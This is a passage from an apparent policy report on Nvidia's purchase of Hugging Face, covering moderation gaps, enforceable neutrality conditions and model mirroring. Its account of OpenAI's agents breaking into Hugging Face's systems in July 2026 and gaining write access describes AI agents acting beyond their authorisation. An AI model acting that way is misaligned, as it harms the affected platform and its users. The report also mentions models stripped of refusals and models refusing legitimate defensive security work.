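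404 Media found copies of about a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face, more than 5,000 in all. Many had names such as "Test model", so a moderator who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People located the copies through a separate website.

404 Media identified the copies with a spreadsheet from two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, which listed the deleted models with a checksum for each. Renaming a file does not change its checksum, so Hugging Face could also compare such a list with the checksums of its own files and find every exact copy without running any models. An uploader could avoid detection by altering the file slightly, but 404 Media found thousands of unaltered copies.

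The company would still have to decide whether each match broke its rules. 404 Media points out that the content policy doesn't explicitly ban models that imitate real people. The policy's ban on sexual content made without consent clearly covers an image in a gallery, but less clearly a file that could produce one. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* more specifically bans projects designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, and it lets moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed. Under a similar rule, a file's name and the folder around it would count as evidence.

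### Counting models without safeguards

Models that no longer refuse harmful requests have multiplied on Hugging Face. The site listed more than 6,000 models tagged "abliterated" in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). They still make up only about one in 500 of the hub's models.

The tag is an imperfect measure because hobbyists publish compressed copies of popular models under the same tag, so one model can appear many times. It also misses models that never had safeguards or lost them without anyone saying so. To find these, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, mapped the links between models and their training datasets. It started from a small set whose status the researchers knew and inferred the status of the rest from the links. For instance,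 a model trained on data from which someone had deliberately deleted the refusals would probably refuse few requests.

Hugging Face's policy does not specifically ban models for answering harmful requests, so a large number of these models is not evidence that the company fails to enforce it. The company does sometimes remove modified models. In October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, for breaking its content policy. According to the security publication Hive Security, as relayed by Qazinform, no evidence linked the decision to Nvidia. The account does not include the rule that the model broke, so users cannot tell whether similar models are at risk. Suspicion of Nvidia was predictable while the sale was pending, and publishing a reason would have been the easiest way to address it.

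The security researcher Düzgün scanned more than 3 million repositories and found malware in five "uncensored" models, according to the Japanese news site Gigazine. One of these was harmless when published on 14 November 2026 because nothing in it could start the hidden program. An update on 26 November activated the malware, which stole saved passwords. Hubs therefore need to check files again when publishers change them. The scan also shows that one researcher can search the whole hub for some kinds of harm.

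### Cost, scale, principle or law

Hugging Face neglects even cheap enforcement measures, such as comparing checksums and closing the accounts of people who repeatedly upload banned material. Civitai, a smaller company, deleted 50,000 models when it thought its card payments depended on it. Its task was easier because most of those models carried the name of the person they imitated. Still, the comparison suggests that a weak incentive to act holds Hugging Face back more than a lack of money does.

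The size of the catalogue may explain failures among obscure files, since no team could look at 3 million models, but it does not explain the failures among the most popular image editors. An audit could compare the 500 most-liked Spaces with 500 random ones that do similar work. If scale were the problem, the popular group should have far fewer violations, because moderators could easily check it first.

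Hugging Face also has a principled reason for restraint. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that the harm a model can do depends on context, and that the company weighs competing concerns in each case. This reasoning is consistent with tolerating models without safeguards, but it is harder to reconcile with hosting the deepfake tools, because the company put consent at the centre of its own rules. A public log of rejected reports, with reasons, would show whether moderators had reviewed these tools and chosen to keep them or had never reviewed them.

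The law has had some effect, at least on the wording of the rules. In late 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to make sexual images of children. The company then changed its terms to require all account holders to reduce the risk of their uploads being used to produce such material or pro-terror material. It could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to enforce the new terms. Yet when AI Forensics examined popular Spaces the following June, it found none that screened what users typed or uploaded. The Australian duty applies once the company becomes aware of a breach, through reports or its own checks, so a company that checks less has fewer breaches it must act on.

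American law gives hosts a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, and Hugging Face has a dedicated address and a formal procedure for them. To isolate the effect of legal pressure, the company could publish how long it takes to act on these complaints and on reports of sexual images made without consent. Because the same firm handles both, a large gap would suggest that legal liability matters more than staffing, although some of the gap could come from copyright complaints being simpler to judge.

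Publicity may matter as much as any of these. Hugging Face removed models after journalists sent it links, though it had left similar ones up for months. A research group could test the effect by randomly splitting a list of comparable violations and reporting half through the site's ordinary button and half through a newsroom. If the models reported by the newsroom came down much faster, the company's ordinary reporting system would be the weak point.

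The EU's ban on nudifiers was due to start in December 2026, before Nvidia expects to take over, so audits before and after the sale could help separate the effects of the two. If AI Forensics repeated its audit in January, any improvement would be more likely to reflect the law or the bad publicity than Nvidia's money. Researchers should test from both inside and outside the EU, since a company responding only to European law might block the tools only for European visitors. An improvement that came only after the sale would point to Nvidia's resources or its greater concern for its reputation.

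## Whether a promise to stay open can be enforced

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open, both in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and in a post by Huang on Nvidia's blog. Under the promises as they stand, almost nobody could make Nvidia stop if an audit later found that the hub favoured the company. A competition authority could change that by attaching conditions before the sale closes.

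### What Nvidia promised and what it left out

Listed American companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between quarterly reports. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated record of such filings, shows that Nvidia reported the purchase under "Other Events", a heading for news that the rest of the form does not require companies to disclose. Inside the Suits identifies three commitments in the filing: the platform will stay open, model makers and users will still choose what they upload and download, and Hugging Face will continue to support other chipmakers. Nvidia describes this as "consistent with" existing practice and names no rival.

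In the blog post, Huang also promised that developers will choose their own clouds, inference providers and frameworks (software libraries for building models), and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. Inside the Suits attributes the promise about chips to Huang's personal account on X, but the same sentence appears on Nvidia's blog, so the company has made it too.

| Matter | SEC filing | Blog post |
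|---|---|---|
| Uploads and downloads of the user's choice | Yes | Yes, for "every model builder" |
| Support for rival chips | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of cloud and inference provider | Not by name | Yes |
| No need for Nvidia's chips | No | Yes |
| Order of search results | No | No |
| Default routing of requests | No | No |
| Prices and free allowances | No | No |
| Use of download records and private files | No | No |
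| How long the promise lasts | No | No |

"Existing practice" can plausibly be read in two ways, because Hugging Face has rewritten its default routing rule and cut its free allowances without any change of owner. A lawyer for AMD would argue that the phrase means the service as it now is, so Nvidia has to keep roughly what users have today. A lawyer for Nvidia would argue that it includes the freedom Hugging Face has always had to revise its service, which would allow Nvidia to make equally large changes.

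The promise about uploads can't be quite literal either, since Hugging Face already bans some content and removes models. It allows moderation, as it should, but it also allows Nvidia to drop Chinese models if a government orders it to. Nvidia warned investors of such restrictions in the same filing.

Supporting "every model builder" will get harder as Nvidia gains more reasons to favour some of them. In August 2026 it announced a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside to support open AI in the United States, according to Mint, and it publishes its own Nemotron models. Nvidia could rank Poolside's models and Nemotron higher in search results without stopping anyone else from uploading.

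The Italian software company noze praises the commitments for being precise enough to check. It suggests testing whether users can still point Hugging Face's software at a different address, whether the hub's programming interface still works with today's libraries, and whether publishers can still put instructions for any company's chips on their model cards. These are good tests of whether the hub stays open, but a hub could pass all of them and still send most requests to providers that use Nvidia's hardware.

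### Who could take Nvidia to court

Nvidia addressed the filing to its shareholders, and American law lets them sue over false statements that cost them money. But a promise about the future is false only if the company didn't mean it at the time, and the law also protects forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Shareholders would then have to show that the promise mattered to the share price. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst's note on the purchase, called the deal immaterial to Nvidia's future financial results. If Nvidia succeeded in tilting the hub in its own favor, its profits would also rise, so shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

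Developers have a contract with Hugging Face, not Nvidia, and Hugging Face has rewritten its terms before. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when someone has reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A chip start-up that had spent heavily on Hugging Face's tools might try this argument, but it would have to persuade a judge that "support" meant something definite, such as working code within a week of a model's release.

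Rival chipmakers could bring an antitrust suit, but they would have to prove that Nvidia had used its market power to harm competition. That takes years and does not depend on whether Nvidia broke a promise. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act bars the largest online platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. It applies only to platforms that the European Commission has designated, and Hugging Face is probably too small to qualify.

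The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier order on privacy. Users cannot sue under the law against such deception, so they would depend on the agency to act. The FTC would also find it harder to prove that a company broke a promise to stay open than a promise about fees, which it could check against invoices.

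The remaining parties who might enforce the promise are the companies that signed the purchase agreement. Once the deal closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, and a subsidiary does not sue its parent unless someone has arranged for it to be able to. The founders of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's arranged this when they sold to Unilever in 2000. The agreement created an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission, and in 2022 that board sued Unilever for selling the Israeli part of the business. The two sides settled and the sale stood, so the board had more influence than control. Huang's announcement does not mention a comparable body for Hugging Face, though Delangue could still ask for one.

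### Eleven days without Huang

When Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026, Inside the Suits noted that neither the filing about it nor the attached press release mentioned Hugging Face. The commitments in the September filing survived because they belonged to the company. But on Inside the Suits' reading, the promise that nobody would need Nvidia's chips now came from Huang, who no longer held a post there.

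Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company still planned to expand Hugging Face and that its "commitment to customers, partners, and shareholders will not change". Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, thought the company had shown that it could operate without its founder but had not yet shown who would decide its direction.

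On the same call, Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, said it "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The board reinstated him six days later, after President Trump had lobbied for his return, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. An investor who sold shares because of Jones's remark would have a poor case, because Jones was describing what the board intended that day. Huang's promises about the hub are much like Jones's remark. Nvidia could intend to run the hub neutrally in 2027 and change its mind in 2029 without having lied.

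The episode was a weak test of the hub promises, because none of them has to be kept until the sale closes. Delangue said on CBS on 6 December that he still trusted Nvidia with his company (*CBS News' Transcript (2026)*). Since his return, Huang has told Congress that open models are important to American leadership in AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, but a company can believe that and still prefer that people run open models on its own chips.

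In early December Nvidia delayed its quarterly report and admitted in a filing that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report*. The admission concerns financial controls and undisclosed relationships, not Hugging Face, but a regulator deciding whether to let Nvidia report on its own compliance would be right to consider it.

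### What Microsoft and IBM did with their promises

Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in June 2018 and completed the purchase that October. It promised that GitHub would operate independently and that developers could still use any programming language, tool, operating system or cloud. Microsoft had a motive to break the promise about clouds because its own cloud business competes with Amazon's and Google's. It has largely kept that promise, and developers still use GitHub to deploy software on rival clouds. GitHub also made private repositories free for small groups in 2019 and for teams of any size in 2020. Since 2024 its coding assistant, Copilot, has let users choose models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake.

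GitHub's promised independence from Microsoft weakened gradually. In 2018 Nat Friedman, GitHub's incoming chief executive, said the company would keep developing its own text editor, Atom, alongside Microsoft's competing editor. GitHub announced Atom's retirement in June 2022. In August 2025 Friedman's successor, Thomas Dohmke, said he was leaving. Microsoft did not replace him and moved GitHub into its CoreAI division.

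Users also objected to changes that no promise had covered. In 2021 GitHub launched Copilot, whose underlying model OpenAI had trained on public code, much of it from GitHub. A group of programmers sued the following year. In December 2025 GitHub said it would start charging for automated jobs that customers run on their own machines. It postponed the charge within days, after an outcry.

IBM bought Red Hat, the largest seller of open-source business software, for $34 billion in a deal announced in October 2018 and closed in July 2019. It promised to preserve Red Hat's independence, neutrality and partnerships with other cloud companies. IBM kept that promise, and Red Hat went on to build joint products with Microsoft and Amazon even though IBM has its own cloud.

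Many organisations ran CentOS, a free equivalent of Red Hat's paid operating system. Red Hat had said it would support CentOS Linux 8 until 2029, but in December 2020 it announced that support would end a year later. In June 2023 it began limiting the complete source code of its paid system to customers, which made free copies harder to produce. Red Hat has maintained that these decisions were its own and not IBM's. That may well be true, but people who had planned on nine more years of updates still lost most of them.

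| Company | Contested change | Announced | Time since the purchase closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Early end of CentOS Linux 8 | December 2020 | 1 year 5 months |
| GitHub | Copilot, after training on public code | June 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
| GitHub | Retirement of Atom | June 2022 | 3 years 7 months |
| Red Hat | Full source code for customers only | June 2023 | 3 years 11 months |
| GitHub | No separate chief executive | August 2025 | 6 years 10 months |
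| GitHub | Charge for jobs on customers' own machines, since postponed | December 2025 | 7 years 2 months |

Inside the Suits plans to check Nvidia's promises when the deal closes and again a year later. A check at one year would have missed every change in the table.

Both purchases support the view that a large owner will keep its most visible promise, but they are weaker evidence about quiet favouritism. If GitHub had supported each new feature on Microsoft's cloud a few weeks before Amazon's, few people would have noticed, and nobody seems to have tracked this. Also, neither Microsoft nor IBM dominated its cloud market as Nvidia dominates AI chips.

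Red Hat's users did have one enforceable protection, the software's open-source licences. These let volunteers and competing companies start AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux as replacements for CentOS within months, and both survived the later restrictions. Hugging Face's libraries also carry open licences, so Nvidia could not take back the code already published. The ranking formula, the routing service and the stored files have no such protection.

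Nvidia's own purchase of SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, is the most similar case, but it is too recent to serve as a precedent. When Nvidia announced the purchase in December 2025, it promised to keep Slurm open-source and neutral between hardware makers. The Justice Department has examined the purchase as part of its wider investigation, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Nvidia has owned SchedMD for just under a year, and the first dispute at Red Hat took longer than that to arise, so an absence of trouble so far would prove little. Slurm users could record how long support for new AMD and Nvidia chips takes to arrive, which would give regulators evidence of how Nvidia treats neutral software it owns.

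### The terms and the reviewers

Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's stockholders $11.9 billion in cash, according to secwatch.observer, and the sale needs regulatory approval before it can close in the first half of 2027.

The shares set aside to keep employees, worth up to $1 billion, affect neutrality because they would give the people who choose the hub's defaults a personal stake in Nvidia's share price. If Hugging Face has about 250 employees, the number assumed earlier for a hub of its size, the awards would average up to $4 million each. Companies usually release such shares over several years, so an engineer who resigned over a new ranking formula might give up a lot of money.

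The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face covers more than harm to rivals. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing two unnamed sources, that officials wanted to know if the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic channel through which AI reaches its users, what leverage the platform might bring it, and which companies compete with Hugging Face. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

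Much may depend on which services officials count as competitors. If they count every service that stores files or runs models, Hugging Face has many rivals and its owner has little market power. If they count only general-purpose libraries of open-weight models with millions of users, it has very few rivals.

The department is asking these questions alongside an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Nvidia could reward the hub's partners in this way. An inference provider that wanted more chips might agree to drop a rival's hardware, and no rule about the hub's website would cover that agreement.

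Such investigations often take years, and this one may lead to nothing. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock. Reuters found no sign that he was involved in the investigation, but its report came out before he lobbied for Huang's return. The law also allows the government to challenge a merger long after it closes, but in November 2025 the FTC lost such a challenge over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

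Before the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia told investors that competition regulators in the EU, the UK, China and South Korea had sent it broad requests for information about its chip sales, allocations and investments, according to risk disclosures that the stock-research site TipRanks reproduces. These requests were not reviews of the purchase.

The European Commission might not have an automatic right to review a takeover of Hugging Face. It normally examines a takeover only if both companies have large sales in the EU, and even the lower of its two tests requires €100 million from each. Hugging Face takes in about $150 million a year worldwide, so its EU sales may be too low. But Germany and Austria can review a purchase based on its price if the target does enough business there, and national authorities can sometimes refer a case to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 when Nvidia bought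 Run:ai, which makes software for sharing AI chips between users. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions in December, after finding that customers had other options.

### The promise that failed to save the Arm deal

Nvidia has tried before to buy a company its rivals depended on. In September 2020 it agreed to pay the Japanese investment group SoftBank $40 billion for Arm, whose designs are used in the processors of nearly every smartphone. Arm licensed those designs to almost anyone, including Nvidia's competitors, and people in the industry often called it the Switzerland of the chip industry. Nvidia promised to keep licensing open and treat customers neutrally.

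Regulators did not think the promise was enough. Nvidia offered Britain's competition authority a formal commitment about its future conduct, but in August 2021 the authority concluded that this would not remove its concerns. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation that October. The French news site Next INpact reported that the FTC then raised concerns too, and that Nvidia told investors it was looking for ways to address them. No solution satisfied the FTC, which sued in December 2021 to block the deal. On 7 February 2022 Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned it, citing "significant regulatory challenges" in an Nvidia release quoted by noze.

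The FTC objected to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm partly because Nvidia would have seen confidential information that Arm's customers, including some of Nvidia's competitors, had shared with Arm. Rival chipmakers that test unreleased hardware on Hugging Face have the same worry.

But noze warns against taking the comparison too far, because Arm supplied something that rivals built into their chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models further down the chain. AMD could not sell an Arm-based processor without Arm's designs, but it could sell AI chips without Hugging Face if it worked harder to win over developers. This weakens the case for blocking the Hugging Face purchase outright. It also strengthens the case for accepting conditions that anyone can check by timing a routing request, whereas Arm negotiated its licences in private.

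In the Arm case, the FTC sued almost 15 months after Nvidia announced the deal. At that pace, a suit over Hugging Face would come in late 2027, well after Nvidia expects to own it.

### Conditions that could make neutrality binding

A competition authority that distrusts the buyer can still allow a merger by demanding a merger remedy, a binding condition on the takeover. Some remedies make the company sell part of the business. The routing service would be the obvious part to sell here, but it earns no markup, and whoever bought it might have its own preferred providers. Remedies that govern the company's conduct fit the problem better. According to noze, authorities usually ask in such cases for interoperability, meaning that rivals' products can still connect, and for access on equal terms.

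The Justice Department used both in 2011, when Google bought ITA Software, whose flight-search program many competing travel sites used. A five-year court order required Google to keep licensing the program on reasonable terms, keep spending about as much on its development as before, and stop its own staff from misusing competitors' data. The duty to keep investing is most worth copying, since neglect would be the easiest way to hurt AMD on Hugging Face. The order expired in 2016, and in April 2018 Google closed the version of the service it offered to smaller developers.

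Regulators have also set conditions on placement. When the cable company Comcast took control of NBCUniversal in 2011, it acquired the business channel CNBC, which competes with Bloomberg's television channel. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required Comcast to include independent news channels wherever it grouped news channels in its line-up. Bloomberg complained within months that Comcast had left it out. FCC staff ruled for Bloomberg in 2012, and the full commission upheld the decision in 2013, more than two years after the complaint. Channel numbers are much simpler than a search ranking that changes every hour, so a hub rule would need a faster way to settle disputes.

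Conditions for Hugging Face could fill the gaps in Nvidia's promises along these lines.

| Gap | Possible condition | What a monitor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | A published formula that ignores who owns a model and which chips it suits | Whether Nvidia's models outrank equally popular ones |
| Default routing | A published rule, with notice before any change | Where unaddressed test requests go |
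| Support for rival chips | Equal review times for code from every chipmaker | How long each submission waits |
| Download records and private files | No access for Nvidia's sales and chip-design staff | Access logs and interviews |
| Prices | The same charges for every provider and publisher of a given size | Contracts and invoices |
| Duration | Ten years, with a review after five | Whether rival hubs have grown enough to end the conditions early |

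Outsiders can check much of the ranking, routing and support, as the tests described earlier suggest, but they cannot read the company's access logs. When the European Commission accepts conduct conditions, it usually requires a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that the company pays and the Commission approves. Microsoft accepted one when it bought LinkedIn in 2016, along with five years of conditions that let competing networks keep working with its Office software. The Commission can also require quick arbitration, so that rivals don't have to wait for officials to take up their complaints.

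In the United States, the Justice Department asks a court to turn the conditions into an order, and a company that disobeys is in contempt. Usually only the department can enforce the order, so AMD would still have to persuade officials to act. The ticket seller Ticketmaster and the concert promoter Live Nation merged under such an order in 2010. In 2019 the department said the company had repeatedly broken the order's terms, and the two sides agreed to extend it and add an independent monitor. In 2024 the department sued to break the company up.

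In 2020 China imposed a similar condition on Nvidia, approving its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, only if it kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law. The finding came during trade talks with the United States, whose export controls had barred Nvidia from selling China some of its best chips, so it is poor evidence that Nvidia acted in bad faith. The case does show that one government's condition can conflict with another's law. A duty to host every builder's models could create the same conflict if Washington restricted Chinese models.

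Penalties would also have to be large. Suppose a tilt earns G a year and runs for n years before anyone proves it, and the chance of proof is p. A fine F makes the tilt unprofitable on average only if p × F exceeds n × G. By the earlier estimate, G would be about $3 billion if steering raised Nvidia's chip sales by 1%. With three years and an even chance of proof, the fine would have to exceed $18 billion, or $1.8 billion for a tilt worth 0.1% of sales. EU law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue for breaking a merger condition, which at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate would be about $46 billion. But $18 billion is more than three times the €4.3 billion that the Commission fined Google in 2018 over its Android phone software. Frequent checks would help more than a higher maximum, because they reduce n and raise p together. If a monitor found the larger tilt within six months and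 had a 90% chance of proving it, a fine of $1.7 billion would be enough.

Nvidia's statements to a reviewing authority could bind it more than a blog post does, even without formal conditions. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Facebook began linking them in 2016, and the Commission fined it €110 million for supplying misleading information. An authority could ask Nvidia in writing how the hub will rank models and who will see download records, and keep the answers on file.

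Nvidia could also bind itself by contract, as Microsoft did with Nvidia in 2023. Nvidia was worried that if Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, it could keep its games off Nvidia's streaming service. Microsoft signed a ten-year agreement to supply them, and Nvidia then supported the purchase. Nvidia could sign ten-year agreements with AMD, Intel and Cerebras on routing, code review and data, without waiting for the Justice Department to ask. Each company could then sue if Nvidia broke the terms, even if Nvidia's leadership had changed.

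## Whether users could move if a hub closed or changed

Users can leave a hub at any time, whereas merger conditions can take years to enforce. But the threat of leaving can restrain an owner only if users have somewhere to go and can take what they rely on with them.

### What users could take with them

Weights are ordinary files that work the same way on any server. Anyone with enough disk space can copy a public repository, including its configuration file, model card and version history. But much of a hub's usefulness comes from what the site adds around those files.

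| On Hugging Face | Can an outsider copy it? | What a move would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, settings, model card | Yes, if the licence allows | Nothing |
| Links between a model and its descendants | Mostly, from the labels on model cards | Links that publishers never labelled |
| Discussions | The text | The accounts behind it |
| Download counts and likes | As a snapshot | A continuous record |
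| Search and Trending | No | The ranking, and the data on visits behind it |
| Demos in Spaces | The code | The free chips |
| Private models | No | Everything, unless the owner has a copy |

Private models are a large gap in any rescue plan. When Hugging Face passed a million public models in 2024, Delangue said it hosted nearly as many private ones, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*.

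Software defaults also tie users to the hub. One setting controls the address that Hugging Face's library downloads from, but a company may have to change it in many places. If a company has 200 programs that load models, and an engineer needs half an hour to change and test each one, the move would take 100 hours, or $10,000 at $100 an hour. Nobody can update the addresses in old research papers and course notes.

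### Making a copy and checking it

A mirror is a complete copy of hosted files that someone else keeps and serves. To mirror the Swahili model, a program requests the repository's file list, which includes a checksum for each large file. It downloads the three weight files, calculates their checksums and discards any file whose checksum doesn't match the list. It then serves the files at URLs laid out like the hub's, so users only have to change the hub address in their settings. The program might check for new versions every night.

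A mirror's operator also has to decide what to do when the hub deletes a model. If the mirror copies every deletion, it will lose all its files if the hub deletes everything, but if it ignores deletions, it will keep serving models that the hub removed for making sexual images of real people. The safest course is to keep the files but stop serving them until someone has reviewed the removal.

Hugging Face uses a checksum called SHA-256, which gives every weight file a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its code, so someone who downloads the Swahili model from a mirror can calculate its code in a few minutes and compare it with the laboratory's to check that the file is unaltered.

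The laboratory's checksum has to come from somewhere other than the mirror, because an operator who altered the weights could post a new checksum beside them. If Hugging Face closed, users would have nothing to compare against for models whose publishers had listed checksums only there. In 2015 SourceForge, once the leading host of open-source software, took over a page offering the Windows version of the image editor GIMP, wrapped the installer in advertising software, and described this as mirroring. Anyone who compared checksums with GIMP's own site would have seen the difference.

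A mirrored file can match the original's checksum and still be unsafe, because the original may be malicious. Hive Security describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that reached the top of the Trending list, with more than 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Its model card was copied word for word from the real one, but the repository contained a program that stole data from Windows computers. An exact mirror would have included that program, and its checksum would have matched.

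### What a mirror would cost

A mirror of the most useful models is cheap to store. A thousand models averaging 100 gigabytes take up 100 terabytes, which costs:

100,000 gigabytes × $0.02 = $2,000 a month

Storing the 300 petabytes assumed earlier for the whole hub costs 3,000 times as much, or $6 million a month.

Few users would need the whole hub. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in a 2024 study of Hugging Face that 1% of its models accounted for 99% of downloads, and that more than 70% had no downloads. Today, 1% of the catalogue is 30,000 models. Storing them would cost $60,000 a month at 100 gigabytes each, but the actual cost would probably be lower because many of the most downloaded models are small.

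Delivery would soon cost more than storage. If people downloaded each of the thousand models 100 times a month, the mirror would send out 10 petabytes, which would cost $50,000 at $5 per terabyte. Archiving models for later is therefore much cheaper than running a working replacement.

Copying also takes time. At one gigabit a second, a university could copy the 100 terabytes of popular models in about nine days, soon enough to save them after a sudden closure notice. The full 300 petabytes would take nine months even at 100 gigabits a second, so anyone who wanted to save everything would have to start long before any sign of trouble.

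### Licences and gates that block copying

Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone redistribute a model as long as they pass on the licence text. Meta's Llama licence also allows redistribution, provided recipients get the same terms and a notice of the model's origin. Non-commercial licences generally allow a university to share copies but are risky for a company. If a publisher states no licence, a cautious operator should assume redistribution is not allowed, although courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

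Gated models differ in whether their licences let users share them. Users need Meta's approval to download Llama from Hugging Face, but they may then share the weights, and some have posted ungated copies. UNI, a gated model that a Harvard laboratory built to analyse microscope slides, has much stricter terms. Recipients may not distribute it, and their colleagues must apply separately. If Hugging Face closed, existing users could keep their copies, but only the laboratory could lawfully offer UNI to new users.

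### Where users could go

None of the main alternatives does everything that Hugging Face does.

| Alternative | Owner | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Alibaba | Over 70,000 models and 16 million users in mid-2025 | Most small publishers outside China |
| HF-Mirror | A volunteer project in China | Relays Hugging Face's files | No new models of its own |
| GitHub | Microsoft | Over 180 million developers in late 2025 | Room for large files |
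| Ollama's library | Ollama | Probably a few hundred model families | Datasets, and full-size weights for many models |
| Peer-to-peer sharing | Nobody | Unknown | Gating, moderation and reliable copies of unpopular models |

ModelScope comes closest to replacing Hugging Face, with a catalogue, search, demos and a download tool. But its owner, Alibaba, has its own cloud and models to promote, so moving there would not help users who left Hugging Face to avoid a self-interested owner. Chinese law would also apply, and American defence suppliers could hardly rely on ModelScope while Congress considers restricting the military's use of Alibaba's models.

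GitHub has many users but blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes. Publishers can attach files of up to about 2 gigabytes to a release, so the Swahili laboratory would have to split its model into about 30 pieces. Ollama suits people who want to chat with a compressed model at home, but not researchers who want to train the original further. Two other popular local programs, LM Studio and Jan, get most of their models from Hugging Face and would also need a new source.

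In peer-to-peer sharing, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no company has to pay for delivery. The software automatically checks each piece against a checksum. The French company Mistral released its first model this way in September 2023, by posting a link on X. Earlier that year, someone had leaked Meta's original LLaMA the same way about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers, and takedown requests failed to remove it from circulation. A popular model is therefore almost impossible to lose, but the Swahili model would disappear once the last person sharing it switched off their computer. Publishers also cannot restrict who downloads a model shared this way.

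### The July 2026 break-in

According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. They reached its live systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Most users would not have noticed the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and described no interruption to downloads. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents did reach five customers' datasets, one internal database and a small number of source-code repositories. They also obtained permission to change files. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released, which is reassuring but does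 not show that such a change was impossible.

If the agents had altered a popular model, people who downloaded it between 11 and 16 July would have had no warning. Users who kept older copies or checksums could have spotted the change, but everyone else would have depended on Hugging Face to find it. Relying on a single hub makes a break-in worse because it can affect every program that fetches from that hub.

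After the break-in, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs log in, and to check their accounts for strange activity. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reported that the company revoked some tokens itself after an earlier breach in 2024, when someone may have read passwords and tokens stored in Spaces. Any program still using a revoked token would have lost access until its owner replaced the token.

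Hugging Face's own response is a good argument for local copies. Its staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code, and then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. A company that waits until an emergency to download one may find the hub unavailable.

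### Outages

Hugging Face's worst well-documented outage began on the morning of 22 April 2024 and lasted more than 25 hours. According to the company's account of the failure, *2024-04-22* (2024), the site was slow or unreachable for most users. Programs with their models already on disk could keep running if their owners had set them not to contact the hub first.

Recent failures have been smaller. Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*, which checks the service every five minutes, counts 31 incidents since April 2026, typically lasting three hours. The longest was three days of slow downloads in the Asia-Pacific region from 22 September. From 24 September, some Spaces and rented computing jobs failed to start for 16 hours. On 13 November, Hugging Face's *Degraded performance* (2026) warned that users of its Singapore servers might have slow downloads of files not yet stored nearby. IsDown,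 another monitoring service, recorded about three hours of failed downloads from Singapore while other regions worked normally.

A mirror in the affected region would have helped with most of these. It would also have helped the user who wrote *Repository-specific HTTP 503 when downloading nomic-ai/CodeRankEmbed*, who could see the model's list of files but could not download any of them, though other models downloaded normally on the same machine. A general outage monitor would probably miss a fault like this, even though it stops a program that needs that model just as a full outage would.

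Huang has promised to make the platform more reliable, and these figures are a baseline for judging whether he does. If there are fewer incidents after the sale, users will have benefited from Nvidia's money, and fewer of them will want to leave.

### Life without Hugging Face in China

China is the longest test of whether users can manage without Hugging Face. The company confirmed in October 2023 that people in mainland China could not reach its site. Chinese developers turned to ModelScope and to HF-Mirror, which many use by changing the address setting. They have since produced some of the world's most popular open-weight models, so losing direct access to Hugging Face did not severely hold them back.

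Chinese developers' experience is less encouraging for anyone planning to replace Hugging Face altogether. They replaced its download service with some effort, but HF-Mirror still depends on Hugging Face for every new file, and users who want a gated model still need approval there. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot continue to publish on Hugging Face because their foreign users are there, and nobody in China has built a hub with a comparable worldwide audience.

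### The calls to download everything

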